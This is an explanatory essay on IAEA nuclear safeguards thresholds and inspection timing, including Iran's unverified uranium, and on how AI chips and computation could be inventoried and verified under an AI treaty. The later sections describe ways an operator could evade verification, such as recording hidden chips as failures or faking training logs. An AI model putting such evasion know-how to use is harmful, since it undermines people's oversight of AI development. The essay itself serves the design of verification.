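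The 80% cutoff for plutonium-238 is a convention, although the heat that motivates it is physical. Plutonium with 79% of the isotope is almost exactly as hot as plutonium with 80%, yet 8 kg of it counts as a full significant quantity (SQ).

Neptunium and americium have no SQ, a different kind of convention that comes from legal definitions. Both elements form in reactor fuel, and experiments have shown that neptunium-237 can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. Shea (1999) explained in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* that the IAEA applies safeguards to "nuclear material" as its Statute defines the term. The 1956 Statute lists plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but not neptunium or americium.

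The IAEA's Board considered the weapons potential of neptunium and americium in 1998 and 1999, and the IAEA now monitors them under a lighter scheme. Inspectors look at plants that handle material containing either element and might be able to separate it. They check that these plants operate as the country has declared, without accounting for every gram.

As a result, about 21 kg of the plutonium in the store from the previous section leaves the accounts over ten years as it decays into americium, although the americium is still in the same cans.

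### The dispute over 8 kg

The US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, counts 4 kg of plutonium as enough for a weapon, while the IAEA counts 8 kg. According to Moore, the figures differ because the two bodies make different assumptions about the adversary.

The IAEA's 1983 booklet draws a similar distinction. A national system that protects material from thieves and terrorists may treat a small amount as significant, for instance because plutonium is toxic. International safeguards are chiefly meant to catch governments that want weapons, and a weapon takes a relatively large amount. This is a good reason for having two numbers but a weaker one for making the IAEA's number the higher, because a government has engineers, laboratories and time, and should be able to make a weapon with less plutonium than thieves would need.

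SAGSI's values are for the first nuclear explosive of a country that has never made one. Such a country would probably waste more material and choose a more cautious design than an experienced weapons laboratory. Whether this assumption still holds is debatable, since the figures go back to 1967 and both computing and published physics have advanced greatly since then.

In 1995, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called for the IAEA to cut its significant quantities for direct-use material about eightfold.

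The IAEA's own definition supports the critics. If an SQ is the amount at which a bomb "cannot be excluded", it should be at the low end of what could work. A 4 kg figure from within the US government suggests that 8 kg is not the low end. A defender of the 8 kg figure can answer that the definition also includes the word "approximate", and that inspectors have to plan for a plausible country, not the world's best weapons designers. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which countries to worry about, and no measurement of plutonium could settle it.

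Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko, whom Moore cites, argued in 2016 that the current values may leave some materials under-regulated while subjecting others to needlessly strict accounting. On this view, the IAEA could improve its coverage and save money by moving effort from the over-regulated materials to the under-regulated ones.

Weapons designers prefer the nearly pure plutonium-239 that comes from fuel with a low "burn-up", meaning fuel that spent only a short time in a reactor. Its significant quantity is 8 kg, the same as for the less convenient mixture from power reactors. The Australian government paper *Plutonium isotopics non proliferation and safeguards issues* found a good case for stricter measures on low burn-up plutonium, and expected no major cost to the IAEA or plant operators because this material is only a small share of the plutonium under safeguards.

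Such distinctions are also risky, because if inspectors treated low burn-up plutonium as the dangerous kind, governments might wrongly come to regard the rest as safe. The US government has disclosed that it successfully tested a weapon in 1962 with plutonium it described as reactor-grade. The Australian proposal avoids this problem by adding scrutiny of the best weapons material without reducing scrutiny of the rest.

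### What a smaller number would cost

Moore's main point is that lowering the plutonium value would cost money. He estimates that cutting it from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of funds, and its member states would have to pay for the extra work, so any proposal to change the value becomes a political argument among them.

A simple example shows how the number turns into work. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and an inspector measures some of them, chosen at random. If someone has emptied r of the N cans and the inspector measures n, the chance of missing every empty can is roughly

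(1 − n/N)^r

The IAEA wrote in 1980 that it usually aimed for a detection probability of at least 90%, and most often 95%. The inspector has to measure 62 of the 200 cans to have a 95% chance of noticing that 8 kg is gone. The figures for smaller thefts come from an exact calculation with the same formula.

| Plutonium removed | Cans to measure for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of detection if the inspector measures 62 cans |
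|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 62 | 95% |
| 4 kg | 105 | 78% |
| 1 kg (an eighth of the present SQ) | 190 | 31% |

In the store with 200 cans, halving the SQ raises the inspector's work by about 70%. With smaller items, the increase is closer to Moore's doubling. If the same plutonium were in 2,000 cans of 100 g, the inspector would need to measure about 70 cans to catch a loss of 8 kg and about 140 to catch a loss of 4 kg. If the SQ were cut eightfold, the inspector would have to measure nearly every can in the 200-can store on every visit.

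The last column is the best evidence that inspections can still work when the number behind them is disputed. Suppose that the IAEA is wrong and 4 kg is enough for a bomb. Inspectors working to the 8 kg figure would still have a 78% chance of detecting the theft of 4 kg from this store. That is worse than they intended, but a government planning to steal plutonium would still have good reason not to try. An error in the SQ weakens inspections gradually because inspectors are measuring a real quantity, and smaller thefts are harder to detect.

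Halving the SQ wouldn't work everywhere. At a large plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, Kuperman and his colleagues estimated that the smallest loss accounting can reliably detect is 246 kg. That is already many times the SQ, and halving the SQ would double that multiple.

It also helps that the two sides share a unit. The US Department of Energy, Cochran and the IAEA disagree by a factor of two to eight, but they all measure in kilograms of the same metal, and anyone can work out how much inspection each number would require. People who set a threshold for dangerous AI capability would need a comparable unit before they could disagree as usefully.

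Governments also accept the number, which matters because the safeguards system depends on their consent. Hansard's *Nuclear Materials* records that when an MP asked in 1990 whether the British government had agreed the IAEA's criteria, the minister answered that the member states, including the United Kingdom, accepted the definition. An inspector who asks for access to a plutonium store doesn't have to defend the 8 kg figure on each visit, and no country can complain that the IAEA set a stricter one for it alone.

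This acceptance makes the number hard to correct. Moore thinks the system arguably has a "hole" if a country could divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the present SQ. He wants the IAEA to acknowledge the hole, keep evaluating it, and change the values if leaving them alone becomes too risky. The 1983 booklet described the values as provisional, for use until the IAEA developed better ones, but the 2022 glossary has the same figures as the 1980 article for every material in the table.

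## How fast a diversion must be detected

An inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing knows that the amount matters, but not whether she found out in time. The IAEA judges timeliness by the work a country would still have to do to turn the material into a weapon.

The IAEA glossary defines conversion time as the time a country needs to turn nuclear material in a given form into the finished metal parts of a nuclear explosive.

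| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these, such as plutonium dioxide or fresh fuel containing plutonium, and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium | 3–12 months |

Metal needs the least further work. Compounds must first be converted to metal, plutonium in spent fuel must be separated from intensely radioactive waste, and natural uranium and LEU must be enriched. The IAEA gives approximate conversion times, such as "order of weeks (1–3)". Pure compounds tend to be nearer one week and scrap nearer three, although no single factor sets that range.

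The range for uranium below 20% is the widest, and the time depends heavily on the size of the country's enrichment plant. By Cochran's figures, making about one SQ of HEU takes roughly 5,400 separative work units from natural uranium and roughly 1,800 from fuel enriched to 4%. The plant in the earlier example, with a capacity of 6,900 units a year, would need nine or ten months starting from natural uranium and about three months starting from the 4% fuel, both within the IAEA's 3–12 months. A plant ten times larger would need a month or less, so the IAEA's range applies to a fairly modest plant rather than to uranium in general.

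### What the IAEA assumes

The estimates are for a country that has prepared everything in advance. The IAEA assumes that all the necessary plants exist and that the country has tested its methods, for example by making dummy parts from a substitute material. It also assumes that the country has made, assembled and tested the device's non-nuclear parts. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA added that the diversion would be one step in a plan chosen to keep the risk of discovery low until at least one device was ready.

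The estimates leave out the time needed to carry the material to the conversion plant, assemble the device and do anything after that. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, describes conversion time as the minimum time needed to build a bomb, but the IAEA's estimate ends earlier, when the metal parts are finished. Breakout time, a term also used in discussions of AI, is broader still, because it runs from the decision to break the rules to possession of what they forbid.

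All of these choices make the conversion times shorter than most countries would manage. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated that a small, hastily built plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel could start work four to six months after construction began. That alone is longer than the 1–3 months the IAEA allows for spent fuel. But a country could secretly build the plant before it touched any declared fuel, and inspectors who only counted fuel would not notice. The IAEA therefore can't rely on the extra months unless it has other evidence that no hidden plant exists.

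### From conversion times to inspection schedules

The 2001 glossary defines detection time as the longest that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and the IAEA wrote there that it should "correspond approximately" to conversion time. It then set three target times, called timeliness goals:

- one month for unirradiated direct use material, such as separated plutonium or fresh HEU
- three months for direct use material in irradiated fuel
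- one year for indirect use material, such as LEU and natural uranium

These goals determine how often inspectors visit. A country could empty a plutonium store the day after an inspection, so inspectors have to return within a month to detect the loss within a month. A store holding at least one SQ of separated plutonium therefore needs about twelve checks a year, a pond of spent fuel about four, and a store of LEU one.

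Most of these visits are lighter than the full stocktake that most plants have once a year. Inspectors use the lighter visits to look for the removal of a large amount at once, which the IAEA calls an abrupt diversion. They can check seals, review camera footage, count items and measure a sample of them.

Monthly visits are not enough to catch slow theft. An operator who took 700 g of plutonium every month would have 8.4 kg after a year, though each removal would be far below an SQ. Inspectors rely on the annual material balance to catch this. A country could also borrow material from another plant to fill the gap on the day of an inspection, so the IAEA has good reason to coordinate some of its checks across the whole country, as its rules require.

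It's hard to establish how often the IAEA meets its timeliness goals. In *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, Heinonen (2017) uses the agency's evaluation for 2000 to describe how it scored itself. The IAEA met the goal in full at a facility if inspectors did all the required checks on time. It met the goal in part if they did the checks in more than 70% of the periods when at least one significant quantity was present, and didn't overrun certain other deadlines by more than 30%. In 2000, it met the goal in full at 85% of the facilities with direct-use material, and in part at another 7%.

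Roberts, however, wrote that the IAEA rarely met these goals and lacked the resources for many more inspections. Heinonen's figures are better evidence for 2000 because they come from the IAEA's own records and Roberts gives no percentages, but the agency was assessing its own performance. Later years are difficult to judge because the IAEA had stopped reporting timeliness separately by 2010 and, according to Heinonen, its 2015 report had no information on whether it had met its inspection goals.

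The pressure on inspectors' time is easier to document. Roberts notes that the amount of material under safeguards, counted in SQs, grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of days inspectors worked stayed roughly constant.

### Why some countries get longer goals

The IAEA allows itself more time in some countries. Under its 2001 glossary, it could use longer detection goals wherever it had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. It now uses the term "broader conclusion" for its finding that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It can draw this conclusion only if the country has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA has found no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared nuclear material or activities. It first did so in 1999.

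The argument for longer goals is that the IAEA's short conversion times assume a country already has a secret plant waiting for the material. If the IAEA has good grounds to think no such plant exists, inspectors also have the time it would take to build one. For spent fuel, the Oak Ridge estimate would add four to six months of construction to the IAEA's 1–3 months for conversion, so a country without a plant would need roughly five to nine months. A three-month goal would then be stricter than necessary.

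This depends on inspectors being able to spot the construction. Finding no signs of a hidden plant doesn't prove that there is none, and Roberts thinks a clever government could exploit the difference. He compares the broader conclusion to "preferred traveler status" because a country that has passed a thorough check faces fewer checks afterwards. A government could earn the status honestly, or appear to, and then divert material between the less frequent inspections.

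The IAEA has since moved further from fixed goals. Its 2022 glossary defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an "acquisition path", a series of steps by which a country could obtain one SQ of material in metal form. In one of its examples, a country diverts spent fuel, secretly separates the plutonium at a declared plant and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors could detect any of those steps, not only the diversion of the fuel.

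The 2022 edition's chapter on safeguards concepts also no longer has an entry for timeliness goals. The IAEA now sets "performance targets" for each country, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period. This lets it put less effort into low-risk countries, but its judgement about each country replaces a rule that anyone could look up. Roberts expected the IAEA to find it hard to apply such judgements fairly to very different countries.

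The old numbers are still in use, however. The 2022 edition has the same conversion-time table as the 2001 edition, and the IAEA cited the one-month goal in a letter to Iran in July 2025.

### Is one month soon enough?

Cochran tested the shortest conversion time against the making of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945. Los Alamos made the bomb's HEU parts from uranium that arrived in batches from an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. He estimated from production records that Oak Ridge had probably not made enough HEU before about 14 July. The last finished parts left New Mexico by plane on 26 July. He allowed two days for the final batch to travel from Oak Ridge and concluded that Los Alamos had made the last parts in nine days or less.

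He therefore considered 7–10 days a reasonable estimate for a country starting from metal today. One wartime case is weak evidence, but it fits the IAEA's assumptions fairly well because the Americans had also finished and tested the non-nuclear parts beforehand.

He was less satisfied with the rest of the table. For unirradiated compounds, he thought one week was realistic and three weeks too generous. For spent fuel, he accepted 1–3 months unless the country already had a plant that separated plutonium under safeguards. Such a country could take plutonium that was already separated, so he thought the row for compounds should apply. He estimated that accounting errors at a large plant could hide one SQ in about a month.

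Cochran objected mainly to the goals. A country with plutonium metal could finish its parts in 7–10 days, but the IAEA gives itself a month to notice that the metal is gone. Even the longest conversion time for compounds, three weeks, is shorter than the goal. He also argued that a month is too short for any response. Before the country finished the parts, the IAEA's staff would have to write a report, its Board of Governors would have to consider it and inform the UN Security Council, and governments would then have to put pressure on the country.

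To fix the first problem, Cochran recommended setting each goal at the short end of the conversion time range. With the IAEA's own ranges, this would require three or four times as many checks.

| Material | Present goal | Checks a year | Goal at the short end | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct use | 1 month | 12 | About 1 week | 52 |
| Irradiated direct use | 3 months | 4 | 1 month | 12 |
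| Indirect use | 1 year | 1 | 3 months | 4 |

Even weekly checks wouldn't leave time for a response, so Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons shouldn't be allowed to hold even one SQ of unirradiated direct use material, or to have enrichment plants or plutonium separation facilities of any size. He thought that if material could be made into weapon parts within a week, the only rule that would help was a limit on who holds it.

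A defender of the IAEA can reply that the goals were never a promise to stop a bomb. Cochran himself records that the IAEA's advisers at SAGSI offered their 1977 numbers as guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. Safeguards also aim to deter diversion. According to the IAEA glossary, deterrence can't really be measured, but it should rise as the agency gets better at detecting diversion.

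Suppose that inspectors visit on the same day every month and that any visit would reveal a diversion. A fully prepared government that takes HEU metal right after a visit has about 30 days until the next one. If it needs 10 days to convert the metal, it finishes about 20 days before the inspectors return, so the fixed schedule gives no warning.

Now suppose that inspectors make the same number of visits, but unannounced and on random days. The chance that at least one visit falls within t days of the theft is

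1 − e^(−t/30)

This gives a 28% chance of discovery within 10 days, 50% within three weeks and 95% within three months. The government can no longer choose a safe moment, so the same amount of inspection now provides some warning. The IAEA carries out short-notice random inspections in some countries, and this calculation is a good argument for using them wherever countries will agree.

The monthly schedule also works better against a government that is less prepared than the IAEA assumes. If some equipment didn't work and the parts took two months to make, even visits on fixed dates would reveal the theft before the parts were ready. Meeting the one-month goal can therefore give warning of a clumsy attempt, but not reliably of the well-prepared one that the conversion times describe.

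So the reply supports the case for deterrence, but it doesn't show that detection would leave time to act. A government that steals one SQ is very likely to be found out within months, whether or not it finishes the parts first, and it has to consider what will happen then. Roberts borrows the question "after detection, what?" from an older article on arms control, and argues that governments fear the consequences of being caught rather than the detection itself.

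Roberts found that the IAEA appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while their governments ran illegal nuclear programmes. Herman Nackaerts, then head of IAEA safeguards, said in 2011 that the major cases had involved exempted or undeclared material. Inspections may have made declared material too risky to divert, or secret material may simply have been easier to use. These four cases aren't enough to tell which.

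The goals also have no effect on material that inspectors don't know about. In 2004 South Korea revealed that it had failed to report nuclear material from enrichment experiments as recent as 2000, and other undeclared material from experiments going back to 1979. The IAEA learned of the most recent experiments about four years after they took place and of the earliest about 25 years after, but it had missed no timeliness goal for that material.

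### Iran's unverified uranium

In Iran, the IAEA has missed the one-month goal by more than a year. Before June 2025 its inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, so they could have noticed a missing cylinder of uranium within days. A timeliness goal is a minimum, and the IAEA can detect a diversion much sooner where it has the staff and access.

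The IAEA lost that access in June 2025. It stopped work at Iran's nuclear sites when Israel began attacking them on 13 June. The United States attacked three of Iran's nuclear facilities on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), published in September, gives the last estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile, for the day the attacks began. The IAEA based the estimate on Iran's declarations, its own checks up to 12 June and the plants' past operating records. The masses in the table are for the uranium in Iran's hexafluoride, excluding the fluorine. The amounts of uranium-235 are upper limits, because the IAEA gives each enrichment as "up to" a given level.

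| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | SQs, at most | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 | 1 month |
| 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 as HEU, 0.5 as LEU | 1 month or 1 year |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 | 1 year |
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 | 1 year |

The 60% uranium matters most. It contains at most 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs at 25 kg each. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg of uranium since 17 May, the date of the figures in the IAEA's previous report. That increase contains about 19.4 kg of uranium-235, which is nearly 0.8 of an SQ in about four weeks.

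An SQ is a planning figure, so 10.6 SQs doesn't mean 10.6 bombs. Robert Goldston, a Princeton professor who works on arms control, estimated that the uranium could make roughly nine bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to AP's *What we know about Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026). Nine SQs of weapons-grade uranium would contain 225 kg of uranium-235, about 15% less than the stockpile holds, which leaves room for losses in further enrichment. Goldston also estimated that Iran had already done 99% of the centrifuge work needed to make this uranium weapons-grade.

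Because uranium hexafluoride is a compound and the IAEA counts uranium enriched to 60% as direct use material, the agency's rules set a conversion time of 1–3 weeks and a timeliness goal of one month. Counting from 13 June 2025, three weeks ended on 4 July and one month on 13 July. On 30 July the agency wrote to Iran that the timeliness goal for one SQ of HEU was one month and that verification was overdue, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A country that matched all of the IAEA's assumptions could have finished its metal parts by 4 July, nearly four weeks before that letter.

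In early September 2025 the IAEA called verification of Iran's HEU "overdue", and in November, after five months without it, "long overdue". By June 2026 the agency had gone nearly a year without access, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium*, and the one-year period for detecting a diversion of Iran's LEU was also nearly over. On 13 November 2026, 17 months after the attacks began, the IAEA told its members that it still couldn't verify either stock.

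The only Iranian site inspectors had recently visited was the Bushehr power station, in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the same month, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, about 15 months after inspectors lost access. That delay is five times the longest conversion time for spent fuel, and HEU takes even less time to convert. Cochran's worry that a month would be too short for a response looks well founded here, although a war is not a typical case.

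Missing a timeliness goal isn't evidence of diversion, as Heinonen points out. In its November 2026 report, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". That leaves open whether Iran has moved the uranium. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, where it had been before the attacks (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Iran has long denied seeking a bomb.

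The conversion time is also a poor forecast of what Iran could do. The IAEA assumes that every necessary plant exists and works, but satellite images showed that the attacks had damaged Iran's declared uranium conversion plant, including the area for making uranium metal. However, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the IAEA can't inspect a country, it can't confirm that its assumptions about that country are too pessimistic, so it has little choice but to keep them.

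Even so, inspectors who return far too late to give timely warning can still check how much uranium there is. Uranium-235 decays so slowly that 17 months makes no difference to the accounts. If Iran shows them cylinders holding 440.9 kg of uranium at 60%, they can weigh and sample the contents and compare the result with the 2025 figure. They had verified 432.9 kg of that stock before the attacks. The other 8 kg was estimated and would contain at most 4.8 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of an SQ. If much more than 8 kg is missing, Iran will have to explain where it went.

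Iran ended the IAEA's monitoring of centrifuge production in February 2021 and removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The agency has written that it will never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges or how much uranium ore concentrate Iran has produced. Inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but they have no reliable total to compare the count with.

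## AI chips and computation as something to count

AI chips are more like Iran's centrifuges than its uranium. A centrifuge separates isotopes and a chip does arithmetic. Neither is dangerous by itself, but a country needs thousands of them to produce enriched uranium or a leading AI model.

Companies train their largest models on specialised chips housed together in data centres. Writers on this subject usually count in H100s, after a chip that the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as multiplications. An H100 can do about 10^15 (a million billion) of them every second.

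Chips are the strongest candidate in AI for something inspectors could count. They are physical objects that nobody can copy like a file, and a few factories make almost all the advanced ones.

### The case for and against the comparison

Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium partly because getting them is the hardest step in making a bomb. The developer of a leading model needs a great many chips, which few companies can supply, though chips don't give off radiation that would reveal them.

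Baker limited his conclusions to AI training that uses industrial-scale numbers of specialised chips. He thought that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. To prepare, governments would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owners' secrets, and to set up a modest inspection system early that they could extend later. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections close to or below what governments accept for nuclear non-proliferation. A lot depends on the preparation, because methods for checking chips were still being researched when he wrote.

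Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, is more optimistic about the supply of chips. He wrote during the bombing of Iran in 2025 that computing supply chains are "much easier to monitor" than nuclear ones, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. This compares suppliers with countries that have the weapon. The nuclear counterpart of a chip factory is a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium, and more than ten countries have built those. That is still far more than one, so Brundage's point holds.

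*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain in more detail. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. There are so few plants that governments could, in the worst case, halt all production.

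This concentration is an economic fact, so it could change. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks it unlikely to change soon, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. He still recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production concentrated, whereas the conservation of mass that nuclear accounting relies on holds without any policy.

The main objection to the comparison is that the chip isn't the dangerous part. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that people can copy knowledge, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials. They think a nuclear framework raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

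Chips also have far more uses than uranium. Uranium mostly goes into reactors or bombs, but the same chips can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or search for new drugs. There are few innocent explanations for 25 kg of undeclared highly enriched uranium, but 5,000 undeclared chips may mean nothing worse than a broken reporting rule.

A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes a middle position. It calls nuclear weapons and AI "more different than alike" but points to one fortunate similarity, that building either requires finite physical inputs.

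Horowitz and Kahn are right about a finished model, and Brundage is right about the hardware needed to make one. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Counting chips could therefore help enforce a rule about training large models, but would do much less to control a model that already exists.

### Chips, computation and electricity

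Proposals to "count compute" can mean counting chips, the arithmetic they do or the electricity they use. These behave very differently.

| | Chips | Computation | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One numbered item | FLOP | Megawatt-hour |
| Can inspectors measure it afterwards? | Yes, if they can find the chips | No | Yes, from a sealed meter |
| Visible from outside the building? | No | No | Often, because the heat has to leave |
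| Nearest nuclear counterpart | Centrifuge | Separative work | Reactor heat |

Chips are easy to account for because each one is a separate item that can carry its own number, like a sealed fuel assembly. An honest count should therefore be exact, unlike the count at a plutonium plant, where some material stays in the pipes. The usual material balance applies, with scrapped chips among the losses.

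Chips aren't conserved, because factories make new ones and old ones break or wear out. As with plutonium in a reactor, inspectors can still keep track if every gain or loss leaves a trace. New chips do, since they come from a few factories, but scrapped chips are harder to verify. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and reports that 5% of them fail each year. The operator could secretly remove 5,000 working chips and record them as failures, just as the operator of a plutonium store could hide a theft by overstating radioactive decay. To check, an inspector can ask to see the 5,000 dead chips and read their serial numbers.

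Computation is much harder to account for because it is used up as the chip performs it. Enrichment leaves a record in the uranium, so an inspector who measures the feed, product and waste of the plant in the earlier example can calculate that it did about 6,900 separative work units, even a year later. But a chip that ran at full capacity for a month looks the same as one that sat idle, and its output data and waste heat don't reliably show how much arithmetic it did.

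Electricity is easier to observe because energy is conserved. Nearly all the power that enters a data centre turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove. A site that draws 6 megawatts (MW) gives off enough heat to warm about 143 kg of water by 10°C every second. If it cools by evaporating water, as some sites do, it uses roughly 260,000–420,000 litres a day. An inspector can measure these flows without going near the chips, as the IAEA can measure a research reactor's power from its cooling water. However, the inspector can't tell from the heat whether the chips were training a model, running one or simulating the weather.

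Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared chips with the other things that AI developers need. Data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, so they are easy to hide. Electricity and water have many other uses, so inspectors who accounted for them would have to look into a lot of unrelated business. Chips are specialised and bulky, so the working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, recommends accounting for how companies use them.

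### The most a site can compute

No chip can run faster than its peak speed. This gives a limit on what any site can do:

FLOP done ≤ number of chips × peak speed × time

Suppose someone hides 5,000 H100s in a warehouse. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the limit is

5,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 = 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day

or about 1.3 × 10^25 in 30 days. For comparison, the four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten examined for their limits would ban single training runs above 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, depending on the draft.

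A chip's peak speed is higher on shorter numbers. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Baker and colleagues use 1.98 × 10^15 in one of their calculations, and using that figure here would double the limit for the warehouse. Inspectors and the operator would have to agree on which kind of operation they were counting, much as the IAEA has to specify whether it means kilograms of uranium or of uranium-235.

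Inspectors can also work out the limit from electricity use. Each H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the warehouse draws about 6 MW. Dividing the daily limit by 6 gives about 7 × 10^22 FLOP per megawatt-day of electricity.

This looks much like the reactor rule of about a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat. Both rules let inspectors use something they can measure from outside to set an upper limit on something they can't see. A company with 100 H100s can do no more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, whatever it says about its software, just as a small research reactor can't secretly make a bomb's worth of plutonium in a month.

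The reactor rule is much more durable because it comes from the number of neutrons that each fission releases, which does not change, while the computing rule comes from the engineering of one chip. If new chips did 40% more computation per watt each year, a 6 MW warehouse filled with the latest chips could do about twice as much computation after two years and more than five times as much after five. Inspectors would have to revise their ceiling with every generation of chips and know which generation was in the building.

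The ceiling can also be far above the amount of computation actually done. According to Baker and colleagues, chips can run at anything from under 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task, the hardware and how well engineers have written the software. The 5,000 chips might therefore do 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a day or 4 × 10^23, and the electricity bill wouldn't show which. Inspectors of a reactor can then check the fuel, but for chips they need the operator's records and a way to test those records.

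### How accounting for computation would work

The first step is an inventory. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a "Hardware Inventory Report", the counterpart of the list of nuclear material that a plant gives the IAEA. A data centre would list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and send the list in confidence to an international body.

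Krawec's study looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools, and she rates this one as having low feasibility because nobody has the power to demand the report. Making the list would be fairly easy, since companies already know what they have bought. She gives her highest rating to a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records, which researchers could build without anyone's permission.

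Inspectors then have to check that the chips are where the list puts them. They could visit and read the numbers on a random sample. They could also check newer chips remotely. In one proposed method, a trusted computer at a known place sends a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can make. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be no more than 300 km away. Barnett wants governments to require new chips to have such a check and to stop working if they can't confirm their location. That wouldn't cover the millions of chips already sold, so inspectors would still have to visit those.

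The operator also has to keep a log of what the chips did. For a training run, the log holds the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model saved along the way. For a model in use by customers, it holds the requests and the answers. To guard against later changes to the log, the operator can give inspectors a fingerprint of each record as it's made. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the record, and it changes completely if anything in the record changes. Inspectors then have evidence of what the log contained without having read it.

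Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could test the log by repeating some of the work. For training, they would pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, run the declared code on the declared data from the first, and see whether they reach the second. For a model in use, they would rerun a random sample of the logged requests and compare the answers with the logged ones. They would do this on a small set of computers that both sides trust, so that the operator's secrets stay on the site.

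A little probability shows how many repeats they need. If a share p of the logged work breaks the rules, one random check misses it with probability 1 − p, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If n random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can therefore be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the logged work is in breach. With 300 checks the limit is 1%, and with 10,000 it's 0.03%. The size of the data centre doesn't affect these percentages.

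The larger the company, the more computation 1% of its work represents. At a company with a million chips, 1% of the work is what 10,000 chips could do, or twice the output of the hidden warehouse. To rule out a breach as large as 5,000 chips' work, inspectors would need 600 clean checks instead of 300. That still takes little effort, and the principle is the same as measuring a random sample of plutonium cans.

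The calculation assumes that repeating a computation always exposes a breach. But chips can give slightly different answers to the same computation, because rounding errors depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Baker and colleagues think operators could remove these differences with little overhead when running a trained model, for example by using whole numbers. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some experiments the natural variation was small compared with the differences caused by cheating.

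A dishonest operator could also write code that only looks like training. The code might load the finished model from a file labelled as data, so that repeating the run would produce the right checkpoint without any learning. Inspectors can look for this by examining the code and shuffling the order of the data, but the working paper acknowledges that these defences are rules of thumb and that someone could invent a new attack.

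### Balancing the chips' time

Repeating logged work does not reveal work that the operator left out of the log. To detect that, inspectors need something like a material balance, counted in chip-hours instead of kilograms. They compare the hours the chips ran with the hours the logged work should have taken.

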